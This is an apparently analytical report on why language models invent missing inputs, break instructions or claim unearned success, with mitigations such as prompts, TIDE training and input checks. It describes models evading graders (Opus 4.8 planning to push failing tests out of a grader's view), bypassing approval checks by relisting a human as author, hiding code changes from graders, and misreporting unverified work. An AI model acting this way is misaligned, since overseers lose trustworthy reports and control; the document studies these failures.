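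Another case is closer to a faulty input. The user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that, according to the computer's clock, had already passed. A helpful assistant would have pointed this out and asked for a new date. The model instead speculated that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Anthropic considers such cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage of training, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. The examples come from fairly early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar open reasoning in the final model.

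Their disappearance from the reasoning text doesn't prove that the tendency disappeared. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations during training and found signs of similar unspoken reasoning in about 5% of episodes. In about 0.5% of episodes, that reasoning was exploitative. If these samples are comparable with the transcript review, someone who read only the reasoning text would miss most reasoning of this kind.

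Anthropic reports that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, and that Opus 4.8 misleads users about its success less than earlier models did. But when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a draft of this assessment, the review pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which is behaving in a certain way because the model expects training to reward it. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal. Without such a test, we can't tell from the low rate of bad behaviour whether the model behaves well for its own reasons or because it expects someone to check.

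The same review of training transcripts found both failures in Opus 4.8, which sometimes made up missing inputs without mentioning the problem and sometimes used narrow semantic arguments to get around an explicit constraint. Anthropic says earlier models also showed these behaviours, and lists them separately from speculation about graders. The categories could overlap, but the published account doesn't connect the invented inputs with any reasoning about credit.

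#### A plan to get past a grader

One incident from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.8 comes close to meeting every criterion for strategy. To keep Opus 4.8 from finishing too early, a second model acted as grader. It read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent a message telling Opus 4.8 to keep going if it found signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the message and concluded that some of the failing tests did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

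The plan shows that the model knew about the failures, wanted the grader's approval and meant to hide the evidence. It apparently also believed that its solution was good and the grader was wrong, so it may not have thought of this as passing off bad work. Anthropic describes attempts to bypass such graders as very rare.

In another incident, Opus 4.8 knowingly broke an instruction when there was no apparent grader. Users had told it not to retry when a service reported too many requests, but in some cases it did. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the instruction's author had anticipated these errors, but argued that stopping would "throw away good results" and that the stated goal took priority. It was trying to finish the user's job, so a test that checked only whether it knew about the instruction would wrongly classify this as a strategic shortcut.

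### What the chain-of-thought monitors count

To estimate how common such behaviour is, OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor for signs of deception on a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. For later models, OpenAI reports 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, based on large samples of traffic from before GPT-5.2's release.

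On harder prompts, which resembled traffic that had previously led to deception, the deception rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.4% for GPT-5.2. But if the figures are comparable, GPT-5.1 was deceptive more than three times as often as the version of GPT-5 before it.

#### How many flags are false?

OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall), and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision). Recall may carry over to real traffic reasonably well, but precision often doesn't, because it depends on how common deception is. OpenAI doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in its test set.

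Let d be the true share of deceptive responses and f the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags. Then

flag rate = 0.84d + f(1 − d)

Suppose f is 1%. For gpt-5-thinking, 0.021 = 0.84d + 0.01(1 − d), which gives d ≈ 1.3%. In 10,000 responses, the monitor would catch about 111 of 133 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 99 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags would be false.

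The table shows this calculation for all four models. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the later monitor was as accurate as the earlier one, which OpenAI doesn't say.

| Model | Flagged | True rate with no false flags | True rate if 1% of honest responses are flagged | Share of flags that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 20% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 47% |
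| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 9.2% | 8.1% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 62% |

The 1% is only an assumption. If the 81% precision carried over to real traffic, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be about 2.0%. The flag rate limits f, because a monitor that flags 2.1% of all responses can't wrongly flag much more than 2.1% of the honest ones.

This limit implies that either deceptive conversations made up much less than half of the test set, or the set's honest conversations were much harder to judge than ordinary ones. If half of the conversations had been deceptive, a precision of 81% would mean that the monitor had wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones.

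False flags don't undermine the finding that gpt-5-thinking improved on o3. If both models had the same number of false flags, the improvement was larger than it looks. The flag rate fell by a factor of 2.3, but if 1% of honest responses were flagged, the true rate fell by a factor of about 3.4. The absolute rates are much less certain, particularly the lowest ones.

#### Deception and strategy are different counts

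Even a perfect monitor for deception would not measure strategy, because only one of the categories of deception that OpenAI names directly involves the pursuit of credit. That category is reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The others are lying about which tools ran or what they returned, making up facts or citations, sounding more confident than the reasoning justifies, and claiming to be working in the background when no work is happening.

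In one category, gpt-5-thinking was rated more deceptive than o3. The system prompt required it to cite sources, and it knowingly didn't. But in many of these cases there were no relevant sources, so the model could have obeyed only by inventing a citation. Breaking the instruction was defensible in those cases, and it shouldn't be counted as deception.

The monitor can also miss invented inputs. If the reasoning discusses an absent X-ray as though it were there, as Asadi and colleagues found, the answer matches the reasoning and the monitor has no contradiction to flag. Models that write no chain of thought can't be checked this way. OpenAI notes that these models may have similar problems, which are much harder to study.

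### Impossible programming tasks

Programming gives a model more opportunities to claim success without achieving it. In OpenAI's test with impossible programming tasks, the deception rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for the newer gpt-5-thinking, which did better on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle and was more likely to admit that it had not solved the task.

OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for such admissions during training, so the improvement is evidence that rewards shape this behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model anticipates the reward, because rewarding admissions would also weaken a mere habit of claiming success.

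The rate rose by eight points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but part of the rise came from what OpenAI considers good-faith attempts, so it overstates any increase in attempts to deceive. On a similar test, Apollo's stricter definition removed nearly all the deception counted, which is another reason not to treat every failure on an impossible task as strategic.

Anthropic tests separately whether Claude notices a problem and whether it reports the problem. Anthropic argues that when early versions of Claude left out important information, they usually hadn't noticed it. Newer models increasingly notice such information but don't mention it, perhaps because they are too focused on the task or because the information would be inconvenient.

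In one test, a small program analyses data containing a few broken measurements and may treat them as zero, which biases the result. The main failure was that Claude noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often, and Opus 4.8 never reported false numbers. If the model had noticed the flaw, inability can't explain the earlier failures. But Anthropic did not vary the model's incentives, so the model could have left the flaw unmentioned because it read the request narrowly, as asking for an average but not for a check of the code.

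### Failures in everyday work

Tests such as these deliberately create obstacles and traps, so we can learn little from them about ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post, summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal programming sessions with a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic published the review in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude screened the sessions for fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and people then grouped the results.

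| Pattern | Occurrences in 886 sessions |
|---|---|
| Stating an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Claiming that work was done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Bypassing a safety restriction | 9 |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 |
| Inventing key details that the model had never observed | 3 |

The post also describes a sixth pattern, repeating a mistake after a correction, but gives no count for it. The last two rows of the table are closest to the failures in this report and total only seven occurrences. The true number may be higher, because a person examined a session only if it looked clearly wrong to Claude. Even so, unchecked guesses were far more common than ignored instructions or invented details in this kind of work.

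The post's author thinks that in many of these cases the model knew it was wrong and went ahead anyway. Some of the cases support this. In one session, Mythos 5 found that a code change needed two people's approval because an AI agent was listed as its author. It retrieved a trick it had saved earlier, listing the human user as the author so that one approval would be enough, and tried this until a permission check blocked it. Its reasoning set out the whole plan. In another session, it reasoned that it should not take over the user's screen during a video meeting, then used its screen-capture tool anyway.

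Other cases look more like carelessness. Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy after checking only one type of error. It later estimated that the release had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, when the real figure was about a million. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off before the release began, because it repeated another agent's claim without checking the time.

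In the case most like an invented input, Mythos 5 opened a session to investigate a possible security flaw, did nothing in it, and then wrote a report stating that the flaw existed. When the user objected, the model checked the session, found no activity, and wrote that "we never looked". Because that statement came after the check, it doesn't show what the model had registered when it wrote the report.

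A false claim can also be a poor way to earn credit. After a few offline checks, Mythos 5 told a user that it had verified a revenue-reporting workflow "end-to-end", without ever running it. The user ran it immediately and got an error. A model trying to impress this user would have done better to run the workflow first. But a grader that only reads reports might have rewarded the same claim in training, so the claim could be a habit learned there.

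### Does the model admit it afterwards?

If a model hides a failure from a grader but tells a user about it, that suggests it hid the failure to get the grader's approval. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes a test close to this comparison. In some training exercises, Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic gave Claude models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the changes. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes in 96.2% of its summaries. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, and the other models tested disclosed them less often.

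The training sessions are good evidence of strategy, since the concealment was aimed at the grader and helped the work to pass. The summaries are harder to interpret. They show that Sonnet 5.5 can recognise the hidden changes in a record and will usually report them unprompted, but not what it would do during a task, when an honest report might keep it from passing. Finding that out would require a summary written under the same grading.

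In a related test, Anthropic left the answer to a programming task where the model could find it, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measured how often the model used it without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5. Using the answer may be sensible, but not saying where it came from makes the work look like the model's own.

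#### Training models to confess

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the answer's score. The model therefore loses no reward by confessing that it broke a rule, even if breaking the rule raised the answer's score.

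OpenAI tested the confessions on tasks that bring out hallucinations, instruction violations, reward hacking and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the user doesn't share). When the model hid a failure in its answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

These results show that a model can often identify its own failures, which rules out inability as a general explanation. They are weaker evidence that it was aware of the failures when it answered. A model that wrote seven bullets by oversight can count them afterwards, and one that summarised a missing report can reread the prompt and find no report. A confession may therefore come from checking the answer afterwards rather than from recalling a deliberate choice.

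Researchers could test this by giving the same prompt and answer to another model of similar ability. If the second model found the failures equally well, the original model would not have needed any special self-knowledge to confess them. If the original model could report failures that can't be detected from the text, such as a guess presented as knowledge, that would be better evidence that it was aware of them.

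### Evidence for simpler causes

Very small models invent missing information almost every time. In Usman's test with a social media post and no replies, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers. A model this small is unlikely to have been working out what a grader would reward. Habit is enough to explain its behaviour, and may well be enough for larger models too. But the same output can have different causes in different models, so results from small models can't establish whether GPT-5.5 or Claude is taking a strategic shortcut.

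In Usman's prose test, a system-message rule against guessing nearly stopped the models from inventing missing inputs. This rules out inability, because the models could notice the gap once the rule drew attention to it. The result fits habit and inattention well, but a strategic model would also stop inventing inputs, since a rule against guessing suggests that guesses will earn no credit.

GPT-5.5's behaviour in the same experiments looks more like a conflict between rules. It was honest in prose and in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and it invented a reaction only when the form required one. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a format as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.2's behaviour with missing charts is similar. On either account, the model makes up an answer in order to follow instructions. It admits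 the gap when the format allows, which counts against a general plan to hide missing inputs.

#### Two readings of the unused option

In the runs where software enforced the form, five open models reported missing evidence 12 times, always for the level of controversy. Usman sees signs of strategy in this. He argues that the models used the option only where it had no downside, because the other fields already contained a full answer.

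The pattern is too lopsided to be chance, but it comes from only two of the five models. Qwen2.5-7B accounts for nine of the 12 cases and Llama 3.1-8B for three. The other three models never used the option for any field, so they didn't use it selectively.

Only the sentiment and controversy fields offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer, while the themes and the sample reaction had to be left null. The fair comparison is therefore between sentiment, with 0 uses of that answer in 200 trials, and controversy, with 12. A post's tone may suggest that its audience is positive, but it probably gives fewer clues about how controversial the post is, so a model that filled in whatever came easily would produce the same pattern. Controversy also comes last in the typical output that Usman describes, and a field's position could affect how a model fills it in.

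Ease seems the better explanation for models of this size. Usman's argument depends on them valuing a complete answer, but he did not vary what they could gain from any field. To test his argument, he could change the order of the fields and ask only about controversy in some runs. If the models stopped using the option when controversy was the whole question, that would support his reading.

### Broken instructions and invented inputs

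Most instruction violations are probably not strategic. Models break more instructions as prompts get longer and when rules conflict or apply only under certain conditions, as we would expect if the cause were inattention or inability. A strategic model would also gain little by ignoring a word limit that a simple program can check. It would be more likely to satisfy the constraints that the grader checks and neglect the others.

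Some violations, such as Opus 4.8's retries and GPT-5's missing citations, are deliberate but not strategic. In these cases the model prioritized something else, usually the user's apparent goal. Strategic violations also occur, such as the plan to hide failing tests from the grader, but published rates are low and mostly cover training or programming.

Habit is the most likely cause of invented inputs, and strict formats and rewards for complete answers strengthen it. Models can register internally that an image is blank and still describe what it shows, but there is no evidence that they invent more when they expect to get credit for it. The invented approval in Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 is the most suspicious case, because it removed an obstacle to a deletion. However, the approval would have helped to finish the user's job whether or not anyone was grading.

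These conclusions could change with newer models. A model that reasons more about graders has more opportunity to act on that reasoning, and if it doesn't write the reasoning down, its chain of thought will look the same as that of a model acting from habit. An easy test would be to tell the model in some runs that the grader can see the missing attachment and in others that it can't, then compare the responses. Developers could repeat this with each release.

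## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

The easiest way to stop a model from inventing missing information is to tell it to use only the material in the prompt. This works well when the model writes prose but often fails when it has to fill in a form. Training and outside checks can do more, though most methods also make the model decline questions it could have answered.

### Telling the model to stay within its material

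In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested such an instruction on questions that the supplied material often answered only in part. In one question, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material may cover only the first two. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions, each with six versions of the material, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answer each of the 30 combinations five times.

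At first, the system prompt said only that the model was an advisory assistant and that its reference material followed. Mohammadi then added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say so if the material did not cover part of the question.

| Outcome | Haiku 4.5, before | Haiku 4.5, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made an unsupported claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
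| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Withheld an answer that the material contained | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Both models could evidently keep to the material when the prompt asked them to. The 71% and 90% came from the original prompt, which had not ruled out general knowledge, so they don't measure how often the models disobeyed a clear instruction. Mohammadi counted any claim that went beyond the material as unsupported, so some of those claims may have been true.

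The instruction that brought the improvement also led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers it could have given. However, the share of parts it refused on safety or policy grounds fell from 12% to 2%, so the instruction may not have made it less likely to answer overall.

The errors that remained were mostly exaggerations. For example, if the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might answer that the score needed is 6.5. Haiku judged all the responses, including its own, and missed many of these errors. When Mohammadi used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge instead, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The main result still held, since Sonnet found unsupported claims about only 2% of the uncovered parts for Haiku and 9% for Llama.

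This is a small pilot, and one person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the human labels. Mohammadi also cites a study by Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading. Such an instruction may help less when a user attaches the wrong report than when the user attaches none.

### When a form overrides the instruction

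Once the form had required fields, Usman's rule against guessing made no difference for four of the six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 held back from guessing with or without the rule. Llama therefore followed one instruction against guessing almost perfectly but failed to follow this one.

The two tasks differ, but the most likely reason for the different results is that models could follow Mohammadi's instruction without breaking any other requirement. A model answering in prose can write that the material doesn't cover the third part. Usman's form had no place for such a statement, so models had to break either the rule to abstain or the form, and most broke the rule. This fits Usman's suggestion that training makes models treat formats as more binding than abstention.

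If this explanation is right, repeating the rule more forcefully may not help much. A better prompt would specify which instruction takes priority, for example by telling the model to return a short error message instead of the form when the evidence is missing. Usman did not test such a prompt, and it would work only if the receiving software accepted the error message.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

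Developers can also reduce these failures through training. To reduce instruction violations, they can train the model on constraints that a program checks, although this lowered the quality of Tülu 3's chat answers. To reduce invented inputs, they can reward the model for saying that something is missing.

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing content, broken tools or impossible programming demands because its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive in these situations. Some of the programming tasks were too large to finish. The model earned more reward for admitting failure than for inventing an answer, which reverses the incentive created by graders that give no credit for abstaining.

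The training probably accounts for much of the improvement over o3, because it targeted these failures directly. But o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ in other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version of gpt-5-thinking without this training. Its four deception tests also did not measure how often the model claims that something is missing when it isn't, so the number of needless refusals the training causes is unknown.

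OpenAI's later confession training helps reveal failures after the model has answered, but it isn't designed to prevent them.

#### Why invented charts returned

The improvement on missing charts did not last. The failure rate rose from 9% for gpt-5-thinking to about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did even worse, especially under strict output requirements.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to the strict requirements, and describes prioritizing instruction following as a trade-off with other goals. It also says that its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for GPT-5, which doesn't suggest that it had dropped the training on missing inputs. It doesn't explain the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

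Some of the first rise may come from a change in measurement. OpenAI counted responses it classified as deceptive for GPT-5, but it describes the GPT-5.2 measure as whether the model attempts an answer. A reply such as "No chart is visible, but the value is probably 40" might count only under the GPT-5.2 description.

Later training may also have made the model less likely to flag a missing input. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a small model only on questions with their proper images, it lost nearly all of its refusals. A company could unintentionally cause a similar loss by adding a lot of ordinary training, in which every image is present. This is an inference from a much smaller model, and OpenAI hasn't said that it happened.

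Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. The simulation left out conversations with images, so it didn't test whether invented charts have become rarer. In tests where tools were unavailable, Sol noted the problem in its reasoning but sometimes still presented unverified work as complete in its final answer.

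### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues developed a training method called TIDE that teaches image models to decline, and they measured its effect on questions with and without a valid image. It works as follows:

1. **Prepare the examples.** The researchers take 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They pair each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain, which makes 12,000 examples.
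2. **Train the model to match questions with images.** For each question, the model compares five candidates, of which one is correct. This stage changes only the projector, the part that converts visual information into a form the language model can use.
3. **Train the model to answer or decline.** The researchers freeze the projector and train a small set of added weights in the language model. With the correct image, the target is the correct answer. With the black image, it is a statement that the image is blank, and with either wrong image, a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.

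In the matching stage, let s₀ be the similarity between the question and its correct image, and s₁ to s₄ the similarities for the wrong ones. The loss is

−log [exp(s₀/0.2) / (exp(s₀/0.2) + … + exp(s₄/0.2))]

If the model scores all five images as equally similar to the question, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. The loss falls as the correct image scores higher than the others. The final stage averages the usual training loss over the four versions of each question.

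#### What the training changed

The researchers tested TIDE on 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. The rate of invented answers about blank and wrong images fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models, from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after.

The table shows the average of four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Failure counted | Before training | After training |
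|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Invented answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | Invented answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Invented answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training nearly eliminated invented answers about blank images but did much less to reduce them when the image was the wrong one from the same domain. A hospital system that opened another patient's chest X-ray would therefore still be at risk of inventing an answer.

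Suppose ten of every 10,000 questions arrived with a blank image and the rest with the correct one. Before training, the model would invent about seven answers and needlessly refuse about 260 questions. After training, it would invent almost none but needlessly refuse about 1,480. That could be worthwhile for a system that reads scans but would not be for one that describes holiday photographs.

The extra refusals did not clearly lower accuracy on correct images, which was 47% before training and between 46% and 53% after it. But on a separate set of questions, training on the correct images alone raised accuracy by about seven points, while training the same added weights on all four kinds of image raised it by about three.

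Repeating the training can give quite different results. Needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four Qwen runs, and reached 44% in one run with InternVL3-8B. The runs with the fewest invented answers generally had the most refusals. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29% to 10%, with invented answers at about 10%.

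#### Which part of the training matters

Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples of wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced them with unanswerable questions about correct images, the model still invented answers in 77% of cases, so general practice in refusing is evidently not enough. The wrong images don't need careful selection, since randomly chosen ones worked about as well.

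The matching stage contributes less than the paper's theory suggests. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of invented answers from 45% to 73%, and the final stage worked well without it. The researchers prove that a related loss rules out models that ignore the image, but when they trained with that loss, the rate barely changed.

They also tried doing the matching stage last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then stopped refusing when given a wrong image but still refused when given a blank one, which is further evidence that later training can undo earlier training to refuse. Five of the 15 runs did better in this order, so the effect depends on the model.

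TIDE may also help a model abstain when a prompt demands a particular form of answer. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's rate of invented answers from 45% to 90%, but the trained model's rate only from 14% to 16%. Ahmed and colleagues did not test forms with required fields, but this is the closest evidence that training can keep a model abstaining where a prompt often fails to.

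### Checking the input first

If an application expects a file, a program can check that the file arrived before it calls the model. If the file is missing, the program prompts the user to upload it again. The model never receives the request, so it can't invent the file's contents. The check takes almost no compute, and its benefit depends on how often uploads fail.

The check is harder when the user types "the attached report" and forgets to attach anything, because the program doesn't require a file. It would have to search the request for phrases that mention an attachment. This search will miss some wordings and sometimes interrupt a user who means a file from earlier in the conversation.

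A file can also arrive without all of its content. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. At least one program drops visible text in 12 kinds of location, and at least one includes invisible text in 19 kinds. Some programs also ignore number formats; in one example, Excel displays a budget of $1,000, but the model receives 1,000,000. A developer should therefore check the extracted text as well as the upload. Li's tool, Prism, uses the file itself to work out most of what a reader would see, and sends harder cases to a slower check. The first step takes about half a millisecond per document.

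For images, a program can estimate whether the picture fits the question and refuse if the match is poor. The table compares this approach with other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The SigLIP gate uses a separate model that scores how well an image matches text. The probe uses the image model's own internal numbers.

| Method | Invented answers, blank or wrong images | Needless refusals, correct images | Correct answers, correct images |
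|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% | – |
| Ask first whether the image fits | 1% | 71% | – |
| SigLIP gate | 6% | 26% | 38% |
| Probe | 5% | 38% | 40% |
| TIDE, one run | 6% | 29% | 45% |

The gate prevented as many inventions as TIDE in this comparison, but it left fewer correct answers because it can only discard the model's answers. When Ahmed and colleagues set the gate to refuse as often as TIDE on other models, TIDE usually had the lower invention rate. The instruction to abstain hurt performance much more here than in Mohammadi's test, so developers need to measure how an instruction affects performance on their own model and task.

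### Checking the form and the answer

Adding an "insufficient evidence" value to every required field helped GPT-5.5 but did little for most open models. Usman suggests a program that flags every required fixed-choice field without such a value. He says this would have caught every case in which a model invented an answer 100% of the time, but it would have missed the six open models that also reached 100% on the form with the option.

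In Barali and Paudel's experiment, allowing "N/A" and explaining it in the prompt reduced padding considerably. A developer should probably do both and then test how often the model uses "N/A". The software that receives the form must also accept it, or a correct "N/A" will cause an error.

Developers can also require a quotation for each claim and have a program check that the quotation appears in the text the model received. If there was no report, that text is empty, so every quotation fails the check. This should reliably catch invented quotations, although neither Usman nor Mohammadi measured how many failures it would prevent.

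On Usman's support tickets, a simple text search would have rejected GPT-5.5's truthful "no quote available" and missed the customer moods the model had invented. The form therefore needs a separate value for a missing quotation, and the program needs to check the other fields too.

More flexible checks have the same weakness. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a tool that uses a language model to estimate what share of an answer's statements the source supports. It flagged something unsupported in all 20 responses he tested, including the five he considered clean. It counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. An application that rejected every answer with an imperfect score would therefore reject correct refusals. It might then ask the model to try again, which would encourage the model to guess.

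A genuine quotation can also accompany a misleading answer. A model might quote that "many job sites prohibit bots" and then answer a question about a particular site with an unqualified "no". The program would find the quotation, but it would take a person or a model to detect that the answer ignored the word "many".

### Asking the user

A request for the missing report is more useful than a plain refusal, but questions about everything are tiresome. OpenAI treats both as problems. Its GPT-5.4 card lists unnecessary requests for confirmation among deceptive behaviours, and its GPT-5.6 card describes a test of whether a model uses such requests to avoid an already clear task. GPT-5.4 tended to ask for less context in health conversations, which had an advantage because OpenAI found that its answers were more precise when it already had enough information.

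OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This seems a good policy, but OpenAI's description doesn't include rates of needless questions or wrong assumptions. A missing report isn't a routine gap like a missing date format, because no assumption can supply the report's findings.

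Automated systems often have no user to ask, so the model needs to return a status that sends the item to a person. Every needless refusal adds to that person's work. If a model withheld answers as often as Llama did after Mohammadi's instruction, staff would have to handle about 700 of every 10,000 questions the model could have answered.
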